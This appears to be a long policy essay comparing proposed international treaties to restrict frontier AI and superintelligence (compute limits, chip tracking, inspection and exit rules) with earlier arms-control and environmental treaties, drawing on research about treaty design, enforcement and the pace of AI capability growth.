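The draft treaty would bar governments from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in their jurisdiction do so. It defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, so in practice the ban depends on how much computation developers use in training. If a developer exceeds the limits without permission, the treaty presumes it was trying to build superintelligence.

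The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic:

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP each. People could keep using these models. Many are free to download, so governments could not recall them, but they could stop anyone from modifying them on a large scale.

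A training run in the monitored range would go like this:

1. The government reports the run in advance to an international technical body, with the code, the data and an estimate of the computation.
2. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both countries must approve the run in writing.
3. The technical body may examine copies of the model as training proceeds.
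4. If the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour, the technical body can order a pause.

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

Limits on computation would soon stop working if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. So the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, placing auditors in some organisations and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so tracking many of them may be feasible. They admit that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

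### Tracking the chips

Chips are easier to find than software, so most of the verification concerns hardware. The draft measures computing capacity in H100s, after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Any cluster with the capacity of more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The time needed to reach a limit is

*time = C / (N × s)*

where *C* is the computation, *N* the number of chips and *s* the useful operations each chip performs per second, about 10¹⁵ for an H100. Sixteen chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. Small clusters outside the system are therefore tolerable, but a single large hidden data centre could defeat the treaty.

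Governments would have 120 days to find all the larger clusters of chips, register them and move them into declared facilities, though owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The deadline looks unrealistic even under the timeline in the draft's appendix, in which authorities would register clusters of 100 chips by day 100 but clusters of 16 only in the second year.

New chips are easier to track because a few companies dominate production. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, which would give them a reason to join, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules did.

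Inspectors would also have to check what people do with the chips. They could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training needs much faster ones than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not verify how a facility was using its chips, the owner would have to switch them off. Mechanisms inside the chips might allow remote checks, but Scher and colleagues expect reliable ones to take another two to five years.

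### Who could change the limits

An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. Under the council, the Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections and keep the rules up to date.

| Matter | In the draft | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence; governing bodies | Fixed in the main text | The Council, by consensus |
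| Training limits; 16-chip rule | Starting figures in the main text | The Technical Body, unless a Council member objects |
| Restricted research | Broad categories in the main text | The Technical Body, unless a Council member objects |
| Approved training techniques | No list yet | The Technical Body, unless a Council member objects |
| Ways of checking chip use | A list of options | The Technical Body, unless a Council member objects |
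| Exact definitions of AI chips and chip-making equipment | Left to annexes that negotiators have yet to write | The Technical Body, unless a Council member objects |

In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could change the training limits, the chip rule or the boundaries of restricted research at once. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. No procedure in the older treaties is nearly as fast. Adjustments under the ozone treaty take at least six months to enter into force, and adding the Novichok nerve agents to the chemical weapons schedules took about 20 months.

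Under the MIRI draft, this speed would require all other countries to accept almost any future rule in advance, because the Council could rewrite the main text without their consent. The ozone parties also agreed in advance to accept later changes, but only to the limits for listed chemicals, and they all have a vote on those changes. A country that objected to a change under the MIRI draft could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

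The draft's challenge inspections are meant to follow those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but an inspection under the draft would need the Council's consensus, whereas a chemical inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by stationing inspectors permanently at declared sites and forbidding governments to obstruct each other's satellites and other surveillance.

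If a government found credible evidence that another was trying to build superintelligence, it could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the facilities. It would not need the Council's permission beforehand. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, but the United States and China seem unlikely to keep this promise after an attack on their own data centres.

The draft has no article on how many states must ratify it before it enters into force. Scher and colleagues also expect that several agreements would cover different parts of the text, as happened with nuclear weapons. In one possible path to the treaty that they describe, the United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and early work on verification, then tell each other about their most powerful systems and give notice of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test the inspections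 only after that. So even the most detailed AI treaty yet drafted depends on years of smaller steps, though these would be political commitments rather than a framework convention.

### A treaty that pauses AI only when it becomes too dangerous

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposed a conditional treaty in TIME in 2024. Member countries would agree in advance to halt unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals and then develops the idea.

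Their treaty would regulate any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but they leave it to AI safety institutes, the bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, to choose the figure. Other proposals set very different limits. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), chose 10²¹ FLOP, while the campaign group PauseAI chose 10²⁵, which is 10,000 times higher. The figures trigger somewhat different rules, but the range also suggests that nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous.

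Models above the threshold would undergo two sets of audits. Safety institutes or other public bodies would examine the model periodically during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the company's security and risk management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, whether from misuse or loss of control, governments would have to ensure that development paused. Unlike Cass-Beggs and colleagues, Scholefield and colleagues would make no exception for an international laboratory.

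This treaty would probably be easier to accept than MIRI's, because a company could continue as long as the institutes were satisfied. But its trigger is a judgement that the institutes cannot make reliably with current science. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also don't explain what would happen if the American and Chinese institutes disagreed. An institute may be able to examine only models developed in its own country, so the other institutes would have to trust its results.

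They want specific duties because most existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles, while other dangerous industries face compulsory inspections. They accept that framework conventions can coordinate many issues, but propose starting with measures that other industries already use, such as security audits. Later research could settle the less certain details, including the threshold.

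### How the limits would end

Before joining, governments would also want to know how the restrictions could end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specified when its task would be complete. They mostly explain how a single state can leave.

Finke argues that a condition for relaxing the limits should reflect the real danger, be verifiable, leave governments enough control and, ideally, have worked before. These aims conflict. Everyone can tell when five years have passed, but AI may not have become safe by then. A council of experts might judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its verdict. Companies would also have a strong financial interest in formally meeting any condition, even if the danger remained.

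Finke's solution would reverse the order of the ozone agreements and impose the restrictions immediately, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned. The treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for lifting the restrictions. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

This default determines which side has the advantage when countries can't agree. Under Finke's plan, a major power could resume unrestricted development by refusing both the conditions and the extension. MIRI's draft has no end date, so the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely by refusing to relax them.

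Finke would also let states leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened them. The fastest construction of a very large AI data centre took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. MIRI's 12-month notice period gives the remaining members more time to prevent a departing state from racing ahead.

### Detailed treaties and wide treaties

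A "comprehensive" treaty can be one that is detailed or one that covers a wide subject. The AI drafts are detailed but narrow. MIRI's draft would regulate the resale of broken chips, but it has no rules on biased algorithms, surveillance or sharing the benefits of AI. The Council of Europe convention covers far more of people's everyday dealings with AI, but in much vaguer terms.

| | General duties | Specific duties |
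|---|---|---|
| **Narrow subject** | Ozone convention of 1985 | Chemical Weapons Convention; MIRI's draft; the conditional treaty |
| **Wide subject** | Council of Europe convention on AI | Law of the sea convention |

The difference affects which precedents are relevant. The law of the sea talks were slow partly because governments bargained over so many subjects at once. A treaty on training the most advanced models would avoid most of that bargaining, although negotiators would also have fewer concessions to trade. It would leave many countries' main concerns about AI for other agreements, and could be a protocol under a wider framework.

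### The demand for a ban in 2026

US senator Bernie Sanders has called for a comprehensive treaty between the United States and China. In September 2026 he presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links such bills in the United States and Britain to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

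In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a superintelligence ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach, Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

Campaigners want governments to move faster. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges them not to wait for another warning. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute welcomes world leaders' calls at the UN for a slower pace and more coordination, but wants practical solutions.

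A ban in one country would not achieve much alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A national ban might still help bring about a treaty, because American companies subject to the ban would want their Chinese competitors to face the same rule, as DuPont did with CFCs.

### Disagreement about the risk, and limits that age

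Under these treaties, governments would have to give up a great deal because of a danger that many experts consider unlikely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task, and most of the others presumably thought the chance was lower. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody would accept even a 10% risk of catastrophe from a nuclear plant. They add that governments with other worries, such as unemployment or terrorism, could also support a halt. That is reasonable, but a government worried mainly about jobs might not accept foreign inspectors in its data centres or a halt lasting decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty did not exist in 2025, and the White House has since rejected global governance of AI.

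The other common objection is that limits on computation go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of *C* operations made *t* years from now would be worth

*C × 3ᵗ*

operations today. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP would be as good as one of 10²⁴ FLOP now. Developers could then build, without asking anyone, the kind of model that the treaty had banned when it began. The research restrictions are meant to slow this down, and the Technical Body could lower the limits. But lower limits mean that inspectors must find smaller clusters, and Scher and colleagues expect the search to become quite difficult below about 100 chips. A fast procedure can keep the figures current without making them enforceable.

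Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a limit on training does not count. A project listed on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* in August 2026 examined how this affects such limits. Running existing models could be a bigger problem. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought these models were not obviously good enough at AI research to bring superintelligence much closer, but AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research. A treaty that had to control how people use finished models, as well as how they train new ones, would need more intrusive inspections than those in the draft.

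## What the cases show about speed, depth and empty frameworks

Earlier detailed treaties did not reliably bind states sooner than frameworks did, even though supporters favor a detailed AI treaty partly because it would put limits in the first text that states ratify. The table shows the number of years from each mandate, or its nearest equivalent, until the first specific duty applied. For the mine ban, the count starts with Canada's invitation of October 1996.

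| Subject | Design | Mandate | Adopted | In force | First specific duty | Years | Major states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Comprehensive | Oct 1996 | Sept 1997 | Mar 1999 | Mar 1999, ban | 2 | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Mediterranean | Framework | 1975 | Feb 1976 | 1978 | 1978, dumping rules | 3 | None |
| Cluster munitions | Comprehensive | Nov 2006 | May 2008 | Aug 2010 | Aug 2010, ban | 4 | United States, Russia, China, India |
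| Hazardous waste | Hybrid | June 1987 | Mar 1989 | May 1992 | May 1992, consent to imports | 5 | United States |
| Conventional weapons | Framework | Dec 1977 | Oct 1980 | Dec 1983 | Dec 1983, first protocols | 6 | None now |
| Biological weapons | Comprehensive, without inspections | 1968 | Dec 1971 | Mar 1975 | Mar 1975, ban | 7 | Israel |
| Ozone | Framework | May 1981 | Mar 1985 | Sept 1988 | July 1989, CFC freeze | 8 | None now |
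| Tobacco | Hybrid | May 1996 | May 2003 | Feb 2005 | Feb 2005, protection from smoke | 9 | United States |
| Climate | Framework | Dec 1990 | May 1992 | Mar 1994 | Jan 2008, Kyoto targets | 17 | United States (Kyoto) |
| Chemical weapons | Comprehensive | 1980 | Sept 1992 | Apr 1997 | 1997, declarations | 17 | Israel, Egypt, North Korea |
| Law of the sea | Comprehensive | Dec 1970 | Apr 1982 | Nov 1994 | Nov 1994, whole text | 24 | United States |
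| European air pollution | Framework | Not counted | Nov 1979 | Mar 1983 | 1988, monitoring costs | 8 from adoption | United Kingdom, Poland (first sulphur limits) |
| Biodiversity | Framework | Not counted | May 1992 | Dec 1993 | Sept 2003, trade in modified seeds | 11 from adoption | United States; Argentina and Canada (protocol) |
| Autonomous weapons | Protocol to a framework | 2013 | No | No | None yet | 13 so far | Undecided |
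| Pandemics | Comprehensive, with a later annex | Dec 2021 | May 2025 | No | None yet | 5 so far | United States |
| Plastics | Comprehensive | Mar 2022 | No | No | None yet | Nearly 5 so far | Undecided |
| Tax | Framework | 2022 | Due 2027 | No | None yet | 4 so far | United States |

The four frameworks that have produced a specific duty took 3, 6, 8 and 17 years to do so, counted from their mandates. The five comprehensive treaties took 2, 4, 7, 17 and 24 years, and the two hybrids took 5 and 9. The median is about seven years for frameworks and for comprehensive treaties, but it rises to about ten for comprehensive treaties if the biological weapons ban, which postponed its inspections, is excluded. With so few cases, a gap of two or three years between the two designs would mean little, and the differences within each design are far larger.

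Some of the figures also depend on what one counts. The tobacco convention took less than six years if one counts from the creation of its negotiating body instead of the 1996 vote. Leaving out failures also makes both designs look better. The nuclear test-ban treaty, for example, follows the comprehensive design but has still not entered into force.

Speed seems to depend more on who had to agree than on the treaty's design. The mine and cluster munitions bans went ahead without the United States, Russia or China. The three slowest treaties all tried to include every major power. The ozone and biological weapons talks included the superpowers and were much quicker, but the United States had already restricted CFCs in spray cans and given up its biological weapons.

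### The selection problem

States often settle for a framework because they cannot agree on the details, as the ozone negotiators did in 1985. Frameworks therefore tend to cover harder subjects, and simply comparing the two designs' average results would mistake the effects of that difficulty for effects of the design. The bias can also run the other way, because governments tend to want complete rules for weapons they fear their rivals will keep, and chemical disarmament was a difficult subject too.

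*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates a related mistake with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has done any harm. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that kept its rehearsals, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But an orchestra that rarely rehearses may be playing easier music, and governments likewise avoid signing treaties they expect to break.

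Comparing two treaties on the same subject can reduce the problem. The amended mine protocol and the much stricter mine ban, for example, took effect within a few months of each other. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design, because the mine ban's negotiators could outvote objectors and had invited only governments that wanted a ban.

### When good compliance is a bad sign

Downs and his co-authors were replying to scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states generally comply with treaties even without much enforcement. These scholars attributed most violations to unclear rules, weak administrations or events outside a government's control. They favored technical help, better information and ways to settle disputes, and thought punishment did more harm than good.

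Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but suspect that many treaties ask for little. Their explanation uses a model of two countries that would each set tariffs of 100% without a treaty. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. If the victim responds by suspending the treaty for *p* periods, cheating does not pay as long as

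*G(c) ≤ B(c) × (δ + δ² + … + δᵖ)*

Here *c* is the size of the cut, *G* the one-time gain from cheating and *B* the benefit of cooperation in each period. The discount factor *δ*, set at 0.95, makes later losses count for less. As *c* grows, *G* rises faster than *B*, so deeper cuts need longer punishments. In the example, the threat of a two-period suspension is enough to support a 5% cut, but even the threat of ending cooperation forever supports a cut of only about 37%. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the pattern holds whenever a deeper treaty makes cheating more tempting.

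They find several real treaties that fit. The SALT II arms agreement of 1979 limited launchers but would have allowed the number of nuclear warheads to grow by 50–70%, roughly what both sides were planning anyway. Trade rules became deeper in the 1990s as enforcement became stronger. Either party to a dispute could veto a ruling under the older system, but a World Trade Organization ruling stands unless every member agrees to reject it.

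They also call the Mediterranean programme an embarrassing failure because governments reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping. That is probably too harsh, since the programme later added several protocols. But their account does suggest that one of the quickest regimes in the table was quick because its first duties were shallow.

Oil tankers are a more encouraging case. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were at least three times the legal limit. In 1978 governments instead required separate ballast tanks, which made the usual discharges unnecessary. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain ships without the right certificate, which cost owners about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and left less room for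 cargo.

The argument for enforcement has limits, some of which its proponents admit. The treaties that cut American and Soviet missiles around 1990 were deep and contained no penalties, though the end of the Cold War makes it hard to know what either country would have done without the treaties. Downs and colleagues also think that changes in technology, prices and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. The ozone case supports this view, since cheaper substitutes for CFCs made later cuts much easier to accept. But negotiators can write a penalty into a treaty more easily than a fall in prices.

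### A few committed states, or everyone

James Sebenius, whose lessons from the law of the sea are the subject of a 1993 chapter, saw risks in both broad and narrow agreements. A broad package that includes everyone gives opponents many chances to obstruct it. Separate agreements on narrow issues let states join only the ones they like, and so lose trades that would have benefited everybody. Parson (1997), in *International Environmental Negotiations*, summarises Sebenius's advice for the climate talks as starting with modest measures and a limited group, bringing in others over time, and using regular reviews to tighten the rules. Sebenius also warned against long negotiations, because the states that started them grow tired and divided while opponents organise.

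Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made a more formal case for starting with few members in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). In a simplified version of their model, eleven states, ranked from most to least committed, vote on one policy for all members. If all eleven join, the sixth state, in the middle, gets its preferred policy. If only the five most committed join, the third state gets its preferred policy, which is stricter. The founders can admit other states later, once those states are ready to accept that policy.

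Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, objects that this result comes from requiring every state to follow the same policy. A treaty can give a reluctant state a weaker limit without relaxing anyone else's. In his example, without a treaty, four states would each emit one unit of pollution and a fifth would emit two, for a total of six. A treaty among the first four cuts the total to about 3.5. If the heavy polluter joins with a lenient limit, the total falls to about 2.2. The other four accept deeper cuts on average because they get something in return.

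The Montreal Protocol and the later European air protocols set different duties for different states, so Gilligan's objection applies in practice. But the fifth state in his example would be better off outside, benefiting from the others' cuts without making its own. It joins only because he assumes that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts, which he acknowledges is a limitation. Unequal limits can also put states off, as Kyoto's did with the United States.

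Other researchers have since narrowed the disagreement. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that depth has several components, such as how specific the duties are, so a single trade-off between depth and membership is too simple. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, expect large groups to start with shallow agreements but see no reason for the trade-off to persist in follow-up ones. If that holds outside trade, deeper rules could still follow an agreement that starts out broad and shallow.

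### Five states and one common limit

Suppose five states would accept cuts in pollution of at most 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 units. If a treaty sets one cut *c* for every member, and *n(c)* states are willing to accept it, the total is

*total = c × n(c)*

| Common cut | States that join | Total cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 30 | 3 | 90 |
| 40 | 2 | 80 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

Under a consensus rule, the least willing state determines the required cut, so all five states cut by 10, for a total of 50. A protocol that requires cuts of 30 attracts only three states, but their cuts total 90. An even stricter protocol would drive away members and lower the total.

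If each state had its own limit, as in Gilligan's model, and cut as much as it was willing to, total cuts could in principle reach 150. In practice, governments do not reveal the most they are willing to cut. A state willing to cut by 50 has a strong incentive to claim that 10 is its maximum.

The advantage of the smaller group also shrinks if polluting factories move abroad. If outsiders increase their pollution by a fraction *L* of what the members cut, the protocol achieves a net cut of 90 × (1 − *L*) units. When *L* is above about 44%, this is less than the 50 units the consensus text achieves. Trade restrictions on non-members are one way to keep *L* low.

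The result reverses for a danger that any single state can cause. Smallpox, for example, could return to every country as long as it was circulating in one. The outcome then depends on the smallest effort by any state, not the total. If a cut of 10 by every state is enough to prevent the harm, the consensus text prevents it. The protocol with a limit of 30 does not, because two states remain outside and do nothing, so the extra effort by its members is wasted.

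If preventing the harm takes a cut of 30 from everyone, neither treaty works. The consensus text includes everyone but requires too little, and the protocol leaves out two states that can cause the disaster. The members would have to use money, technology, trade restrictions or threats to get those two to accept the larger cut. For this kind of problem, a shallow agreement with everyone may be worth having only if it makes them more likely to accept it.

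### Why some frameworks stay empty

In *Environmental Diplomacy* (1994), Lawrence Susskind argued that the convention-and-protocol approach is slow and tends towards whatever the least willing state will accept. He also warned that principles agreed in an early convention can restrict later action in ways that turn out to be mistaken. The climate convention's lists of countries are a good example.

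His remedy was a standard timetable for all environmental treaties:

1. Half the members of the United Nations agree to open talks on a problem, and governments spend six months defining it and the relevant principles.
2. If half the UN's members agree again, governments have two years to negotiate specific commitments, which half of the participants can adopt.
3. The parties review the treaty every three years. If the second stage fails, governments must wait two years before trying again.

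Parson finds Susskind's criticisms of the existing system partly persuasive but doubts his plan. A fixed deadline could help some talks and ruin others that need more time for scientific work. Counting every state equally also ignores that a few states usually cause most of the damage, and any solution has to include them. Under Susskind's rules, a majority could adopt a text without persuading any of those states to join.

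Susskind also proposed contingent agreements, in which states commit now to act later if they observe a specified change in the environment. This could help governments that disagree about how fast a problem is growing, but they would have to agree on the right response and on whether the change had happened. Scientists took ten years to establish that ozone was declining worldwide. By the time a change is confirmed, the agreed response may be the wrong one, and a commitment rigid enough to be credible would be hard to revise. *Strengthening the Global Environmental Treaty System*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recommends targets that governments adjust as they learn, along with payments for compliance.

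Vague duties alone do not make a framework empty. John Temple Lang, who studied conservation treaties, argued that vague duties and weak institutions together virtually guarantee stagnation. The European air convention had vague duties but strong monitoring, and it kept growing, which is consistent with his argument.

The duties that never took effect seem to have shared a different obstacle. The biological weapons inspections and the rules for autonomous weapons both needed the consent of governments that had objected from the start, and the framework gave those governments no new reason to agree. Liability for hazardous waste got as far as a protocol, but most exporting countries had little to gain by ratifying it. In the ozone talks, by contrast, the opponents changed their minds. William Zartman, who also contributed to the 1993 volume containing Sebenius's chapter, wrote that loose early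 agreements had "fallen forward" into tighter ones, but he doubted that this luck would continue. He expected opponents to organise earlier as science made each country's losses clearer.

### What 224 studies found about enforcement

The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 synthesis by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who reviewed 224 studies and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones. They found that few treaties outside trade and finance achieved their aims. The treaties that did work seemed to do so more by changing what governments regarded as normal behaviour than through slow legal processes.

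In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman recommend enforcement to policymakers because it was the only design choice they found that might make treaties on subjects such as the environment and human rights more effective.

This broadly supports Downs and colleagues, but it does not show that adding penalties to a treaty will make it work, because governments probably accept penalties more readily in treaties they already mean to obey. The word "penalties" also covers very different things. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a plan for a similar review of health effects, groups fines and other legal penalties with "naming and shaming". A government may be willing to risk criticism but not the loss of an export market.

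### The features that went with early and deep duties

For every treaty in the table that took seven years or less, the first specific duty took effect with the main treaty. This includes two frameworks, the Mediterranean and conventional weapons conventions, because governments adopted their protocols at the same time as the conventions. When states waited for the convention before negotiating a protocol, the first specific duty came about ten years after the convention entered into force for biodiversity and fourteen years after for climate. Speed seems to require writing the duties early, though the law of the sea shows that this does not guarantee it.

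Conditions for entry into force also mattered. The mine ban needed ratification by any 40 states, while the test-ban treaty and Kyoto depended on particular countries ratifying.

Voting rules mattered mostly when they applied to later decisions as well as the first text. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, the committee that negotiated the climate convention agreed in February 1991 to decide by consensus except at an impasse. The conference of the parties never adopted such a rule.

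Deep duties went with other features. The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention are probably the two deepest treaties in the table that nearly every state has joined. One grew out of a framework and the other was comprehensive from the start, but they have a good deal in common:

- Both restrict trade with states outside the treaty.
- Both require governments to report specific quantities of listed chemicals.
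- Under both, the parties can change important limits or lists without a new ratification, and can vote if they fail to reach consensus.

Kyoto required detailed reports too, but it had no trade restrictions and no comparable way to tighten its targets. The mine ban was deep and had no trade restrictions, but its members were mostly willing to give up mines anyway. Trade restrictions therefore seem most useful when a treaty needs reluctant states.

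The selection problem applies to these features too. Large chemical companies eventually supported both treaties, and governments may have accepted strict trade rules and fast revision because those companies no longer opposed them. If so, the same clauses would be harder to get into a treaty that a powerful industry still opposed, and they might achieve less there.

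## Which design fits AI's uncertain and fast-moving risks

The usual case for starting with a framework convention on AI has four steps:

1. Nobody knows how large the risks are or which will come first.
2. Detailed rules would soon fit the technology badly.
3. Treaties are hard to amend, so states would be stuck with those rules.
4. States should therefore agree on aims and institutions now and leave the details to protocols.

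In June 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that the technology was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to a United Nations timeline. This uncertainty doesn't clearly favour waiting. If nobody knows when a danger will arrive, it could come before a protocol is in place to address it.

Several people who want early limits, including Miotti, make similar arguments. A former UK defence secretary, in a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, compares the threat from superintelligent AI to that of nuclear war and calls for a ban. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents principles for restraint before new capabilities lead to crises.

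### Do detailed rules age badly?

Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, tested this with an experiment. Through a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes, he recruited 450 law students and lawyers, most of them recent or soon-to-be graduates of American law schools. They had to advise a government in 2039 on whether a new satellite counted towards a treaty limit. Canfil randomly varied three things:

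- **The technology.** The satellite was either a small variation on earlier ones or followed an unusual path that never exactly repeats.
- **The treaty.** Its key terms were either precise, such as "planetary barycenter", or general, such as "gravitational centerpoint".
- **The client.** The government either wanted impartial advice or hoped to launch the satellite.

When the satellite was unusual and the treaty's wording was precise, participants typically concluded that the treaty allowed the satellite and that only a formal amendment could restrict it. Participants given general wording were far more likely to apply the treaty by analogy. The client's wishes changed their reasons but not the overall direction of their advice. Participants advising a government that wanted to launch wrote more about its credibility and less about the text's plain meaning.

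This supports the claim that precise rules become outdated, but it doesn't support waiting, because states can write a general prohibition immediately. Canfil also distinguishes general wording from vague wording. A general ban on "vehicles" in a park covers cars even if its author had only seen carriages. Vague wording has unclear limits, so each government can choose the reading it likes. The duty to take "appropriate measures" in the Council of Europe's AI convention is vague in this sense. Many framework conventions consist largely of such duties, so the experiment offers little support for them.

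Governments have more at stake than contestants, but Canfil also describes a real case. In 1965 news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces were using powerful new tear gases in combat. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" in war but does not mention tear gas. The Nixon administration wanted to join the Protocol, but its own review found that opinion probably favoured applying the ban to tear gas. In 1975 President Ford renounced the first use of tear gas in war. He kept exceptions for some defensive uses, such as controlling rioting prisoners, so the United States conceded less than Canfil suggests.

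Canfil contrasts this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose precise lists he thinks allowed Russia to develop Novichok nerve agents without breaking the treaty. He misreads the treaty, whose general ban covered Novichoks all along, but he is right that its lists left gaps. In August 2020, two months after the first Novichoks went onto Schedule 1, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived an attack with one that was still unlisted.

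An AI treaty could copy the chemical treaty's structure, with a general ban in the main text and figures in an annex. But it would depend more heavily on its annex, because AI inspectors would have to rely on indirect measures of danger that go out of date, such as training computation, whereas chemists can measure how poisonous a substance is.

### The pace of treaties and the pace of AI

Annexes also remove much of the concern that treaties are slow to amend. States can rarely change a treaty's main text quickly, but adjustments under the Montreal Protocol on ozone normally take effect six months after notification. Whether that is fast enough for AI depends on how quickly the technology changes.

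Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured this for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They use the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Their tasks are largely in software. They found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

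*2^(t/3.6)*

| Treaty step | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustment, notification to effect | 6 | 1.7 | About 3 times |
| Novichok listing, proposal to effect | 20 | 5.6 | Nearly 50 times |
| Vienna Convention to Montreal Protocol | 30 | 8.3 | About 320 times |

The 30 months between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol is one of the shortest gaps between a convention and a strict protocol. Public AI models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours if the answers are easy to check. If that limit kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about 8,700 hours in another 30 months, or more than four years of full-time work.

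AI's rapid change weakens the argument for leaving the details until later. The ozone negotiators could wait for better science because the chemistry of CFCs was not going to change. An AI protocol would rest on what scientists knew about the models that existed when it was written, and those models would be obsolete by the time enough states had ratified it. Waiting might give negotiators a better understanding of AI in general, but the figures they put in a protocol would become outdated just as fast as figures written now.

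The trend may not continue, and projecting it very far ahead is unreliable. Over seven years, roughly the median time from a mandate to a first specific duty, it would give a horizon of more than 140,000 years of full-time work, a figure that has little meaning.

Doublings in task length are not always equally hard for AI either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to regular. The finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part, because the best models passed 30 minutes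 some time ago.

Results on tasks with checkable answers may also overstate AI's abilities. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds that the gap is growing. If it stayed at 33 times, or about five doublings, AI's performance on real work would trail the benchmarks by only about a year and a half.

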